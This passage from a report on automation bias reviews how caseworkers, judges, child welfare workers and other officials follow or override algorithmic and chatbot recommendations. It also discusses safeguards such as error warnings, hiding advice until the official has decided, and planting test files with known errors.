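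Research on American criminal justice gives selective adherence more support. In experiments by Green and Chen, which Alon-Barkat and Busuioc summarise, members of the public predicted whether defendants would reoffend. They followed an algorithm more closely when it rated a black defendant as high-risk or a white defendant as low-risk. Stevenson found in Kentucky court records that judges were more likely to accept low scores for white defendants and to override similar scores for black defendants. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) reports that Albright found a similar pattern in the state's bail decisions. The Kentucky judges were deciding real cases, but defendants' race was not randomly assigned, and the judges may have seen differences between defendants that the records do not contain.

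### Benefits advisers and a simulated chatbot

The experiment closest to Marta's situation concerns SNAP, the US food assistance programme once known as food stamps. Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) recruited 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles for *LLMs in social services*. These caseworkers help people apply, but government agency staff decide the claims. The agency staff have more training in SNAP, while the nonprofit caseworkers may have to advise on a dozen or more programmes.

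Between May and July 2025, each caseworker answered 45 multiple-choice questions without looking anything up. One question was whether a client could deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment, and a card gave the client's age, disability status and other details. Specialists in auditing SNAP errors had verified the answers. A control group of 31 caseworkers saw only the questions. The other 94 also saw a suggested answer appear gradually on the screen, as if a chatbot were typing it. The researchers had prepared the suggestions in advance so they could control how many were wrong, from none to 21 of the 45.

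| Accuracy of the suggestions | Caseworkers | Average share of correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| No suggestions | 31 | 49.0% |
| 53–73% | 26 | 57.1% |
| 80–93% | 17 | 73.2% |
| 96–100% | 51 | 76.3% |

The score of 49 per cent without help reflects the difficulty of the questions, which covered topics that government agencies often get wrong. Guessing would have given 20 to 25 per cent. Even the least accurate chatbots improved the average, and the best ones raised it by 27 percentage points. The suggestions did not save time, as the typical answer took 37 seconds with them and 38 without.

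The researchers compared the effects of right and wrong suggestions on the 35 questions for which they had both. Without help, caseworkers answered 38 per cent of these questions correctly. A right suggestion raised this to 73 per cent, and a wrong one lowered it to about 20 per cent. On hard questions, a right suggestion raised accuracy from 22 to 68 per cent. On easy questions, which caseworkers answered correctly about 75 per cent of the time without help, a wrong suggestion cut accuracy by about two-thirds. The exact size of that drop is uncertain because it is based on only four questions.

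The formula for when advice helps on average gives very different thresholds for easy and hard questions. On an easy question, right advice can add at most 25 points, while wrong advice takes away about 50. The advice must therefore be right at least

50 ÷ (25 + 50) ≈ 67 per cent

of the time. On a hard question, right advice adds about 45 points and wrong advice can take away at most 22, so the threshold is no higher than

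22 ÷ (45 + 22) ≈ 33 per cent.

A chatbot that was right half the time would help these caseworkers with hard questions and harm them on easy ones.

### Copying half the answers

A caseworker who had copied every suggestion from the best chatbots would have scored at least 96 per cent, but caseworkers who used them scored 76 per cent on average. On hard questions, caseworkers with a perfect chatbot answered only 65 per cent correctly. Gosciak and colleagues call this the "AI underreliance plateau". They consider it a much larger problem than the wrong suggestions, if real chatbots keep improving.

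The caseworkers relied too much on bad suggestions and too little on good ones, and a single habit could explain both. Imagine someone who copies the chatbot on 55 per cent of questions, chosen at random, and answers the rest as well as the control group did. With a chatbot that is right 98 per cent of the time, this person would score

0.55 × 0.98 + 0.45 × 0.49 ≈ 0.76,

or 76 per cent. With one that is right 63 per cent of the time, the score would be about 57 per cent. Both match the averages that the caseworkers achieved. For chatbots in the middle range, the calculation gives about 70 per cent, a little below the actual 73. It also comes close on the 35 questions that had both kinds of suggestion, giving 72 per cent with right advice and 17 per cent with wrong advice.

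The match does not prove that each caseworker copied at random, since some may have followed nearly every suggestion and others very few. But it fits other signs that they could not tell good suggestions from bad ones. Their estimates of the chatbot's accuracy had almost no correlation with its real accuracy (0.04, where 1 would be perfect). They did not agree significantly more often with better chatbots, and more experienced caseworkers did only slightly better in the test. It is understandable to follow only some of a chatbot's advice when one cannot tell whether it is perfect or wrong almost half the time, and this looks like underuse only to someone who knows the right answers.

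The experiment probably overstates the effect of both right and wrong suggestions. The researchers picked the most helpful right suggestion and the most plausible wrong one for each question, and caseworkers at their desks could look up the rule. On the other hand, 37 per cent of the participants failed an attention check, and people in a busy office may be similarly inattentive. The company Nava, which took part in the research, developed a real chatbot for such caseworkers. The chatbot answered 85 per cent of the multiple-choice questions correctly, but only 76 per cent when the researchers asked the same questions without answer options, as a client would.

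The researchers also varied the invented client's age or gender on most questions and found no significant effect on accuracy, with or without suggestions. They did not vary ethnicity, the characteristic at issue in the Dutch experiments.

### Professionals who ignored a better algorithm

In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested whether people correct a discriminatory algorithm. The researchers, most of them from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, recruited 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany in the summer of 2023. Earlier that year, 528 members of the public had done two tasks, adding up as many sets of numbers as they could in five minutes and deciding how much of an investment's proceeds to return to a lender.

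The professionals then saw 12 pairs of these people and chose one from each pair to hire or to lend to. They knew each applicant's gender, age, nationality, education, income and interview score. Their pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done at the sums, or how much that applicant had repaid. This experiment therefore had an outcome by which to judge a choice, which the Dutch experiments lacked.

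One group of 460 professionals decided alone. Another 474 received advice from a "fair" algorithm that left out gender and nationality. The remaining 477 received advice from a "generic" algorithm that used both and favoured men strongly and Germans to a lesser extent. The researchers told this group that relying on the algorithm might lead them to discriminate.

Both algorithms had little influence. Even when an algorithm graded one applicant well above the other, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would mean ignoring the advice. Most of them would have earned significantly more by always following it, but they earned no more than the group without advice.

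The Commission's summaries emphasise different sides of this result. EU Policy Lab (2024) says people largely ignored the advice, while EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) stresses that they were just as likely to follow a discriminatory algorithm as a fair one. Both are correct, but someone who read only the second might think the professionals had trusted the algorithms blindly.

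Even this weak influence changed who got the jobs and loans. Professionals without advice somewhat favoured women. With the fair algorithm this preference disappeared, and with the generic one it turned into a preference for men. The generic algorithm also tilted choices against Italians. A small influence can have this effect if it goes in the same direction across thousands of decisions, even though most individual choices would look independent. An authority that saw its officials constantly disagree with the software could wrongly conclude that the software's bias did no harm.

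Before choosing, the professionals had stated which kinds of applicant they preferred. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that they overrode the fair algorithm to suit these preferences and followed the generic one more often when it matched them. This pattern may not be selective adherence, because a manager who prefers men will agree more often with an algorithm that favors men even if she never looks at its advice. The researchers also found that personal preferences influenced choices equally in all three groups, so there is no sign that the algorithms made the professionals' existing biases stronger or weaker.

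The artificial task may partly explain the low adherence. In interviews with 13 participants, some doubted that an algorithm could rate an interview, and they also missed having feedback on whether its advice was right. The researchers had no separate data on which to test their algorithms, so the reported accuracy of 85 to 92 per cent may be too high. But other researchers have also found that people make little use of accurate advice. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc cite an experiment by Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi in which participants predicting reoffending did not significantly change their predictions in response to an algorithm, even after feedback about its high accuracy or when they had an incentive to be right.

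### When a correction means extra work

People can also notice a mistake and let it stand. In the *Bias in the Loop* (2025) experiment, people checked labels an AI had assigned to tables of emissions. Some also had to supply the correct label whenever they marked one as wrong. This group made fewer corrections than the others and left more wrong labels in place, though they also changed fewer labels that had been right. The researchers describe a weak tendency to save work by reporting fewer errors.

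Many offices impose a similar burden on officials. Marta's caseworker can approve the proposed refusal with a signature, but to reject it she may have to recalculate the benefit, explain her decision and write a new letter. She then has a reason to accept a figure that looks slightly odd, even after checking it.

In the emissions task, people with a less favourable attitude to AI changed more labels. They made more correct labels wrong, but were more accurate overall because they missed fewer errors. In Los Angeles, by contrast, caseworkers who thought the chatbot more accurate scored higher. The difference probably depends on how accurate people were without the machine. The caseworkers on their own were slightly less accurate than the worst chatbot, so nearly any increase in trust helped them. The emissions task was more objective, and people who checked the labels sceptically could find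 real errors. Neither study assigned these attitudes at random, so people who liked AI may have differed in other ways.

The AI's accuracy on the first three screens did not affect how people checked the next seven. The engineering students in the life-support simulation, by contrast, became more careful after an early wrong diagnosis.

Lee and colleagues cite a study by Sele and Chugunova, who found that people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to intervene on its least accurate recommendations. If officials behave the same way, an authority could record many overrides even though its officials left the worst recommendations unchanged.

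### Real decisions at a university

Lee and colleagues conducted one of the few experiments on real decisions. During the 2021–22 admissions cycle, a selective American university gave its admissions officers a score from 1 to 10 for each applicant. The researchers had built two models that were about equally accurate but gave different scores to more than 70 per cent of applicants. For each of 19,545 applications, the officer saw the score from one of the two models, chosen at random.

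A higher score did not noticeably improve an applicant's chance of admission, even when the two models disagreed substantially. The officers also read essays and recommendation letters, and the university used the scores to direct their attention and set no cut-off for admission. This suggests that officials with a full file and considerable discretion can treat a score as one piece of information among many. The experiment does not show that their decisions were right, because admissions have no single correct answer. Every application came with a score, so the experiment could not test whether having one at all changed how officers worked.

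### Why the results seem to conflict

These experiments often appear together as evidence for or against automation bias, although they made different comparisons.

| Experiment | Participants | Comparison | What was wrong with the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alon-Barkat and Busuioc | Citizens and civil servants | Algorithm or consultants | It contradicted another assessment |
| Kahn and colleagues | Cadets and young members of the public | AI or human analyst | It was wrong in some rounds |
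| Gosciak and colleagues | Nonprofit caseworkers | Right, wrong or no suggestion | It misstated the rule in some answers |
| Gaudeul and colleagues | Personnel and banking staff | Fair, discriminatory or no algorithm | One algorithm favoured men and Germans |
| *Bias in the Loop* | People checking labels | Correction required or not | Some labels were wrong |
| Lee and colleagues | Admissions officers | Higher or lower score | Nothing known, but it depended on the model |

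The Dutch experiments tested whether people give extra weight to advice because it comes from a machine, and the Los Angeles experiment tested whether wrong advice causes mistakes. The results are compatible, because a colleague's wrong suggestions might have misled the caseworkers just as much.

Participants also had different grounds for resisting the machine's advice. The Dutch participants had a written assessment next to the score, and the personnel and banking staff had their own ideas about who makes a good employee or borrower. The caseworkers often did not know the rule, and on hard questions their unaided answers were about as good as guesses. But most caseworkers knew the answers to the four easy questions, and wrong suggestions still led many of them to answer incorrectly, which suggests that people sometimes give way even when they have relevant knowledge.

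Only the 1,345 Dutch civil servants in the table were clearly public officials, and they judged an invented case outside their usual work. The admissions officers made real decisions, but about university places. None of the experiments used officials who decide benefit claims.

None of the experiments gave participants a false or unsuitable record. The client's details in the Los Angeles experiment and the applicants' details in the hiring and lending task were correct. The emissions experiment comes closest to having participants check data, but the errors were in the AI's labels. The input was incomplete in the harder rounds at West Point, where part of the aircraft was hidden and participants could not always work out the right answer from the picture.

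Bad input may be harder to notice than bad advice. A caseworker who knows the rule on medical travel costs can recognise a wrong suggestion about them. Marta's caseworker could know the rule on housing benefit and still approve the refusal, unless she doubted the income figure. Researchers could measure how often officials question such a figure by giving some a file with last year's income and others the same file with September's. The software would apply the rule correctly to both.

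## What officials do with recommendations at work

Between August 2016 and December 2017, some child welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, saw risk scores that a computer had calculated from wrong data. Few experiments on machine advice have covered this situation, and deliberately creating it with real children would be unethical. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) used the accident to test whether the workers followed the wrong scores.

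### The fault in Allegheny County

When someone phones Allegheny County's hotline about possible abuse or neglect, a call worker decides whether to send an investigator to the family. The worker has the caller's account and can open the county's database, which holds hundreds of items about the children and adults involved, such as criminal records and earlier contact with child welfare. In August 2016 the county added the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which condenses these data into a score from 1 to 20.

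The score comes from two models fitted to cases from 2010 to 2014. One estimates the probability that the authorities will remove a child from the home, and the other the probability that somebody will call about the child again. The worker sees the highest score that either model gives to any child in the case. If a child's removal score is 18 or more, the screen labels the case a "mandatory screen-in", meaning an investigation should follow. A worker can still close the case with a supervisor's approval.

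The fault lay in the link between the tool and the database. Some live queries wrongly returned zero, so the tool could count a family with several earlier reports as having none. A format check would have passed these entries because zero is a valid number of reports. But the database was still correct, and a worker who opened the family's history could see the correct information.

The researchers identified the wrong scores by running the models again later and comparing each recalculated score with the one the worker had seen. The two were usually equal or close. The researchers left out cases where the worker had no choice, for instance because the law required an investigation. This left 11,802 cases from before and after the tool's introduction.

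### What the call workers did

Workers closed 34 per cent of the cases labelled mandatory, even though each closure required a supervisor's approval. They closed 43 per cent of the cases that had the label only because of a miscalculation.

Workers responded more clearly to scores that were too low. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, they sent an investigator to almost 60 per cent of the cases whose recalculated score was higher, and to about 30 per cent of the others. Among cases that should have had the mandatory label, they investigated about the same share whatever score was displayed, even when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low.

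The investigators' findings support these choices. Among the families they visited with displayed scores in the same range, they opened a case for services for more than half of those whose score had been too low, compared with 15 per cent of the others. Nobody visited the families whose cases the workers had closed, so these figures cannot show how many underestimated risks the workers missed.

De-Arteaga and colleagues conclude that the workers used other information to correct the scores. But workers who ignored the score altogether might have produced a similar pattern. A history of earlier reports would raise both their concern and the recalculated score, even if they never noticed that the displayed score was wrong.

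The workers investigated 71 per cent of cases with a recalculated mandatory label after the tool was introduced, up from 58 per cent before. The overall investigation rate stayed at about 45 per cent, probably because the agency was already investigating as many cases as it could. The tool therefore seems to have changed which families the workers visited, while they kept using the call and the family's file.

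The recalculation could also make the workers look better than they were. Information about a family can change after the call, for example if somebody identifies a different adult as the perpetrator. If a worker ordered an investigation that uncovered such facts, the recalculated score could rise, which would make the original score look too low. De-Arteaga and colleagues think these changes probably affected the scores less than the faulty queries did.

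The evidence is weaker for scores that were too high. Workers still sent investigators to 57 per cent of the cases wrongly labelled mandatory. This is not a rate of commission errors, because some of those families may well have needed a visit, and the number that workers would have investigated with the correct score is unknown. A removal score below 18 does not mean that a child is safe. Below the highest range of scores, workers showed little tendency to correct for overestimates. They may have preferred an unnecessary visit to an overlooked danger, which would be reasonable if they considered overlooking a danger much worse.

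The share of investigations that ended without services fell from 63 to 56 per cent after the tool was introduced. This suggests that workers chose cases better with an imperfect tool than without one, although comparing two periods cannot rule out other causes.

### Why they could correct the scores

The workers had access to the original data and had learned to read them before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues consider both key reasons for the result. It is unclear whether people hired later, who have always had a score on the screen, would do as well.

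The tool displayed only a number, not the data behind it. The researchers think a worker who knew the family might have noticed the fault if the screen had listed "earlier reports: 0", but that workers might also have trusted the list and stopped opening the database.

Marta Keller's caseworker can likewise check income against the payslip in the file, but cannot check the number of residents against the population register, because the register itself is wrong. The study is good evidence that experienced officials can compensate for a faulty calculation when the right data are available, but it provides little evidence about faults in the underlying records.

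De-Arteaga and colleagues also remark that technical faults of this sort are common but that few authorities disclose them. An agency that publishes its mistakes may be better run than most, so other agencies should not assume that their own staff would do as well.

Judges in Maryland have also received miscalculated sentencing recommendations, though people, not machines, made the errors. Bushway, Owens and Piehl studied these errors, and *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) summarises their finding that wrongly high or low recommendations changed the sentences judges imposed. De-Arteaga and colleagues add that judges tended to discount mistakenly high recommendations but were more likely to go along with mistakenly low ones for violent offences. Special trust in machines cannot explain these effects. Officials may give weight to any official figure, whether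 a person or a machine calculated it.

### What an override rate can show

Most authorities do not have a second set of scores with which to identify the wrong ones. They can more easily count overrides, and a low count can look like proof that officials rubber-stamp the software. But the count depends on three quantities. Let *a* be the share of recommendations that are correct, *d* the share of wrong recommendations that officials override, and *f* the share of correct recommendations that they override. Then

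override rate = (1 − *a*) × *d* + *a* × *f*.

The following three invented offices each make 1,000 yes-or-no decisions and override 3 per cent of the recommendations.

| | Office A | Office B | Office C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 30 | 100 | 100 |
| Wrong recommendations overridden | 30 | 30 | 3 |
| Correct recommendations overridden | 0 | 0 | 27 |
| All overrides | 30 | 30 | 30 |
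| Wrong decisions that remain | 0 | 70 | 124 |

In Office A the software is 97 per cent accurate and the officials catch every mistake. In Office B it is 90 per cent accurate and they catch 30 per cent of its mistakes. The officials in Office C override 3 per cent of recommendations, whether right or wrong, and leave more wrong decisions than the 100 the software would have made alone.

A high override rate is no easier to interpret than a low one. A rate of 40 per cent could mean that the software is wrong in 40 per cent of cases and officials catch every mistake, or that the software is always right and officials wrongly reject 40 per cent of its recommendations.

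The Allegheny figures allow a rough estimate of *d* and *f* for the mandatory label. Workers overrode 43 per cent of the wrong labels and 34 per cent of all labels. Suppose that one label in five was wrong. Then *f* follows from

0.34 = 0.2 × 0.43 + 0.8 × *f*,

which gives about 32 per cent. A wrong label was therefore only about 1.4 times as likely to lead to an override as a correct one. If a supervisor had known nothing about a case except that the worker wanted to close it, this would have been weak evidence of a miscalculation.

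"Correct" here means that the program calculated the label properly, so closing such a case was not necessarily a mistake. De-Arteaga and colleagues stress that the county did not expect workers to follow the score every time. The score estimated long-term risk, but the decision also depended on what the caller had said, whether someone had recently investigated the family, and how many investigators were available. Even an accurate score might therefore not be enough to settle the decision. Before an authority applies the formula, it has to define a wrong recommendation in terms of the decision the law requires, and a recommendation may be wrong by that definition even if the program calculated it properly.

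To estimate *d*, an authority also has to examine cases in which officials followed the software. Every override in Offices A and B was right, so checking only the overrides would suggest that the two offices were equally good. But of the 970 recommendations that officials accepted in each office, none was wrong in Office A and 70 were wrong in Office B. If an auditor established the right answer in 100 randomly chosen accepted cases from Office B, she would expect to find about seven mistakes, and the chance of finding none would be less than one in a thousand.

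### Advice without new information

Researchers can learn something from changes in officials' behaviour even without knowing which recommendations were right. Kentucky is an unusually good case because the state changed the advice it gave bail judges but for a time kept the underlying score the same.

According to the Minneapolis Fed, Kentucky has used algorithms to assess defendants before trial since 1976. The version in force from March 2011 to July 2013 added points for each risk factor. A total of 0 to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high. From June 2011, a new law recommended that judges not set money bail, a sum that defendants must post to leave jail, for anyone at low or moderate risk. Below, "lenient bail" means a decision without money bail.

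A defendant with 13 points resembles one with 14, but after June 2011 only the defendant with 13 brought a recommendation of leniency. In an earlier version of the paper, Albright compares decisions on the two sides of this line. After the law took effect, lenient bail was 13.7 percentage points more common just below the line than just above it. Part of this gap had other causes, since defendants above the line also had a "high risk" label and more often had earlier felony convictions. The gap before the law, when no advice existed, was 6.1 points. The advice therefore accounts for about

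13.7 − 6.1 = 7.6 percentage points,

compared with a rate of lenient bail of only 16 per cent for defendants with 14 points.

This calculation assumes that judges had already used the risk levels before the law required them to. Albright estimates that they had done so in about 81 per cent of cases, which reduces the effect of the advice to 6.2 points, still an increase of well over a third.

Even simpler cases involved people arrested for minor offences who had none of the listed risk factors. Lenient bail for these defendants rose by 14 to 15 percentage points from a base of 66 per cent, although any judge could see that they were low-risk and can hardly have learned anything about them from the advice. Albright's preferred explanation, that following advice reduces the blame for a bad outcome, fits this group well. If it is right, a high rate of agreement with an office's software need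 not reflect trust in it.

Officials may also become less likely to take an action when an authority stops recommending it. Albright cites research by Hausman on US Immigration and Customs Enforcement, where releases fell by 50 per cent after the agency removed recommendations to release people. The agency changed its risk predictions at the same time, so the fall cannot be attributed to the missing advice alone.

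### Back to earlier practice

In a brief for the American Constitution Society (2018), Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found that the risk tool used in Kentucky clearly recommended against jailing a large share of defendants, but had little effect on judges' decisions to jail them. Supporters of the state's law had hoped for a much larger effect. Judges also differed greatly in how closely they followed the tool's recommendations.

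The change was partly temporary. The Intercept (2020) reports Stevenson's finding that the share of people released without posting bail rose by 13 percentage points in the months after the law took effect, but more than half of this gain had disappeared by the start of 2016. "Judges were going back to their prior ways," she said.

These results are compatible with Albright's, which cover 2011 to 2013 and measure the terms of bail. Some defendants who no longer had to pay would have paid and been released anyway, so releases rise by less than money bail falls. A large proportional increase at the margin can also leave most of the recommended change undone.

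In the laboratory, people who work with a mostly accurate aid are expected to trust it more over time. The Kentucky judges came to trust theirs less, perhaps partly because of the feedback they received. A judge who follows advice to release a defendant may hear about it if that person is arrested again. If she rejects the advice, she never finds out that the defendant would have caused no trouble. The only mistakes she sees are therefore ones that more caution would have prevented. A caseworker who refuses benefits is in the opposite situation, because her wrong refusals stay hidden unless the claimant appeals. If such feedback drives trust, officials could come to rely on the same software less in a bail court and more in a benefit office.

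No evidence from Kentucky settles whether this is what happened. Judges may have paid less attention to the law once it was no longer new, or they may have come to doubt the scores. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, a 2025 article on pretrial decisions, examines another possibility. It starts from the observation that scores can misrepresent risk in ways that damage the reputation of both the scores and the judges who use them. Judges who worry about this have a reason to rely less on the scores.

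The rules for overriding may also matter. According to *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment Instruments More Often?* (Anwar, Engberg and colleagues, 2024), the vast majority of places with such tools use them only to advise judges and generally cannot require judges to comply. In Allegheny County, where closing a high-scoring case needed a supervisor's approval, investigations of such cases rose sharply, and the increase lasted. But the data end about 17 months after the tool's introduction, too soon to rule out a decline like Kentucky's.

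### Who benefited from the overrides

Kentucky's judges overrode recommendations for lenient bail more often when the defendant was Black. Before the law took effect in June 2011, Black and white defendants with low or moderate scores received lenient bail at similar rates. Afterwards, white defendants with these scores received it about 10 percentage points more often, although the recommendation was the same for both groups. In the earlier version of the paper, Albright estimates that the recommendation raised the rate of lenient bail by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 for Black defendants.

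If the recommendation alone had decided every case, Black defendants would have received lenient bail 3.3 percentage points less often than white defendants, because their scores were higher on average. In practice the difference was 9.3 percentage points.

Kazim and Tomlinson summarise two explanations from Albright's first paper on the subject (2019). Judges in counties with a larger white population followed the new advice more often. Individual judges were also more likely to depart from it for moderate-risk Black defendants than for similar white defendants.

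These explanations call for different remedies, but a statewide rate cannot show which one applies. Suppose judges follow advice to be lenient in 60 per cent of cases in one county and 40 per cent in another, and treat Black and white defendants alike. If 900 of 1,000 white defendants but only 500 of 1,000 Black defendants appear in the more lenient county, then 58 per cent of white defendants and 50 per cent of Black defendants receive lenient bail. Bringing practice in the two counties closer together would close this 8-point gap, but training judges about bias would not, because no judge is discriminating.

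The estimates for both groups changed little when Albright controlled for the recorded features of each case, so differences in recorded offences are unlikely to explain the gap.

De-Arteaga and colleagues looked for similar patterns in Allegheny County and found little. After the county introduced the tool, workers investigated more of the cases with a recalculated mandatory label for both Black and white children, and the increase was slightly larger for white children. Poverty in the family's neighbourhood made no visible difference to how often workers investigated those cases. Uneven overriding is therefore a risk that an authority should measure, but officials with discretion do not always override unevenly.

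### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

People often cite the Dutch childcare benefits scandal as an example of officials deferring to a discriminatory algorithm. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc report that the tax authorities' algorithm used nationality as a factor in selecting families for checks, and that the resulting decisions discriminated against minorities.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc see the scandal as an example of selective adherence, which plausibly explains how some officials behaved. But a model that selects people for checks can produce unequal results even if every official is careful and unprejudiced.

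In a hypothetical case, 1,000 families with foreign nationality and 1,000 with Dutch nationality claim a benefit, and 5 per cent of each group make a mistake in their claim. A model that treats foreign nationality as a risk factor, but otherwise selects at random within each group, flags 400 of the foreign families and 100 of the Dutch ones. Officials examine every flagged file and judge it correctly, finding 20 mistakes among the foreign families and 5 among the Dutch. Foreign families receive four times as many demands for repayment, although both groups made the same number of mistakes and no official deferred to the model.

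The next model could make the problem worse if its developers treated every unchecked file as correct. Their data would then contain 20 mistakes per 1,000 foreign families and 5 per 1,000 Dutch families. Nationality would look like a good predictor of mistakes because the authority had looked for them mainly among foreign families.

To separate deference from selection, an investigator would have to compare how officials treated flagged and unflagged files with the same contents. If officials demanded repayment more often when a flag was present, the flag influenced their judgement. Officials who do not trust the model at all can still do great harm if a law punishes small mistakes heavily or a manager orders strict treatment of flagged families. Robodebt shows why this possibility matters, since the scheme continued after senior officials received legal warnings.

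Dutch authorities now publish information about their algorithms in public registers. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026) studied one city's register. Caseworkers there use a rule-based program called Avola when they decide who is eligible for welfare. The program's entry covers the data it uses, the laws it implements, the caseworkers' discretion over the final decision, and the complaints procedure. The researchers asked eight people from the municipality, ombudsmen's offices and civil society organisations to map how the system works. Together they identified hazards that the register alone does not reveal, including wrongful refusals that citizens cannot contest.

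A published statement that caseworkers have the final say is useful to a citizen who wants to complain. But Offices A, B and C could all publish it truthfully, so she can't tell from it how likely the caseworker was to notice a mistake in her file.

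## Which safeguards reduce automation bias

An authority can help its caseworkers notice more of the software's mistakes by warning them about errors, changing what the screen shows, training them, or giving them better data to check against. Researchers have tested some of these remedies, but mostly on students and clinicians. Kazim and Tomlinson observed in 2023 that research on automation bias had until recently come from outside public administration, and this is still largely true of research on its remedies.

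### Warnings and reminders

*Check the box!*, the study of staff selection mentioned earlier, compared two kinds of instruction. Its 93 participants, nine in ten of them full-time students, imagined they worked in personnel. For each of two jobs, they had up to ten minutes to choose five of ten applicants, using a dashboard that rated each applicant's suitability. The researchers had planted three wrong ratings per job. The dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential requirement and underrated one because it did not recognise an academic title. Participants could discover these errors only by opening the applicants' profiles.

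A control group read a basic description of the dashboard. A second group also read how artificial intelligence had produced the ratings, and learned that similar systems had made errors and that checking the ratings was essential. A third group read that data protection law obliged them to verify the ratings, that they were responsible for the choice, and that they would have to answer questions about their reasons.

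The group that read about errors checked more, as measured by time, clicks and pages opened, but the group that read about responsibility did not. The responsibility group still agreed more strongly than the control group that they had checked the ratings because they felt responsible (3.50 against 2.64 on a five-point scale). An authority that only surveyed its staff might therefore conclude that reminding them of their responsibility had worked.

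Both instructions told people to verify, so the difference may come from the reason given, since someone who expects errors has something to look for. But the error warning also explained in more detail how the dashboard worked, and the experiment cannot separate the effect of the reason from that of the extra detail.

It is also uncertain how much the warning improved decisions. Across all participants, those who spent longer on the profiles chose more suitable applicants, with correlations of 0.39 for the first job and 0.35 for the second. Checking time therefore accounts for only about 15 and 12 per cent of the variation in the results, and careful people may be better at the task anyway. Participants who had read about errors also rated their own decisions more highly, but two of the four questions behind that rating asked how thoroughly they had checked, so the rating partly measures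 checking.

*Check the box!* excluded four people who had been unusually fast in both tasks. This is a common way to remove careless participants, but in a study of automation bias it may also remove the people who accepted the ratings without checking them. With only about 30 people per instruction, the study could easily have missed a modest effect of the reminder. Earlier studies of accountability also had mixed results.

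A warning costs almost nothing to add, so even this evidence is a reason to try one. But it may work less well in everyday casework. Three in ten of the dashboard's ratings were wrong, which made checking worthwhile, and the whole task took at most 20 minutes. A caseworker whose software is wrong in one file out of 20 would mostly be checking correct recommendations, and she might stop noticing a warning she sees every morning.

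### Scores, uncertainty and explanations

Half the participants in *Check the box!* saw a single percentage for each applicant, and the other half saw separate ratings for education, abilities and personality. The paper recommends the more detailed display because participants who saw the single score spent less time on the overview page. This is weak evidence, since the overview did not contain the information needed to find the errors and one number is quicker to read than three.

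*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing by the European Data Protection Supervisor, recommends showing officials how confident the system is. A confidence score could help them decide which files to examine closely, provided it is low when the software is wrong. In Marta Keller's case it would probably be high, because the software treats the income of 2,000 euros as correct, and the score would then make the wrong refusal look more convincing.

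Another way to show uncertainty is to run two models and tell officials when they disagree. Lee and colleagues used two models in the university admissions experiment to test whether it mattered which score an officer saw. Officers never saw where the models disagreed, so the experiment did not test the effect of showing uncertainty.

Among the 14,305 applicants with two different scores, those whose officer saw the higher one were 0.42 percentage points more likely to get a place, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −0.2 to 1.1. Lee and colleagues conclude that they can rule out effects larger than roughly one point. But the university admitted only about 4 per cent of these applicants, so an increase of one point would improve an applicant's chances by a quarter. The result therefore doesn't rule out an effect large enough to matter to applicants.

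Lee and colleagues think the officers' experience and the university's presentation of the score as a rough guide may explain the small effect, but they did not vary either one. A benefit office could try a similar approach by presenting a flag as a reason to open the file rather than as a proposed refusal. The officers may also have paid little attention to any score, in which case the presentation protected applicants from bad scores but also made good ones of little use.

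Explanations are a popular remedy, but they can make decisions less accurate. The EDPS describes a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose treatments for depression, some of them with recommendations from a machine-learning model. When the recommendation was wrong and came with a simple explanation, the clinicians' choices were significantly less accurate. An explanation typically describes how the system handles a routine case and may not reveal that the current case is unusual.

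For Marta, the software might explain that "2,000 euros exceeds the limit of 1,500 euros", which describes the calculation correctly but draws attention away from the mistake. The explanation "24,000 euros for the whole of last year, divided by 12" would let the caseworker see that the figure covers the wrong period. The EDPS also wants systems to give a clear rationale for their decisions, which is compatible with this approach if the rationale helps an official check the result. The re-analysis by Berger and colleagues suggested that explanations may help only people who learn whether their answers were right.

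### Deciding first, training and planted errors

An authority could hide the recommendation until the caseworker has entered her own decision. She would then have to look for Marta's income herself. Participants in the experiments with pathologists and West Point cadets also decided before seeing the advice, but neither experiment included a group that saw it from the start, so they do not measure the benefit of hiding it. The method does not protect completely, because the pathologists still sometimes gave up a better estimate of their own for a worse one.

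Deciding first also uses up much of the time the software was meant to save. If a full decision takes ten minutes and checking a recommendation takes three, requiring officials to decide first on every file would more than triple the work. Requiring this for a random sample of one file in 20 would add only about 12 per cent. The authority would also learn what its officials decide without advice, which its ordinary records do not show.

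The evidence on training is mostly indirect. The EDPS reports that judges and police officers in the Basque Country often lacked the training to interpret a tool that predicts severe partner violence, and that some followed it uncritically. More training might have helped, but nobody compared trained with untrained users. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) describes measures that American legal scholars have proposed against racial and gender bias in court, such as reminding decision-makers that they are fallible, slowing them down and recording their decisions. It cautions that these measures may not reduce automation bias, which it considers mainly a problem of attention rather than prejudice.

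Letting people experience the software's failures looks more promising. An early wrong diagnosis made the engineering students in the life-support simulation more careful, but early mistakes had no such effect in the experiment with emissions labels. Both experiments gave participants only a short period of practice, and neither involved officials.

An authority could extend this experience by regularly planting files with known errors among the real ones. Officials would encounter errors more often, which makes checking more worthwhile, and the authority would learn how many they catch. These files would need invented claimants so that a missed error harms nobody. It is unknown whether the effect would last for months, and officials might learn to recognise the planted files.

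### When the official cannot act on a doubt

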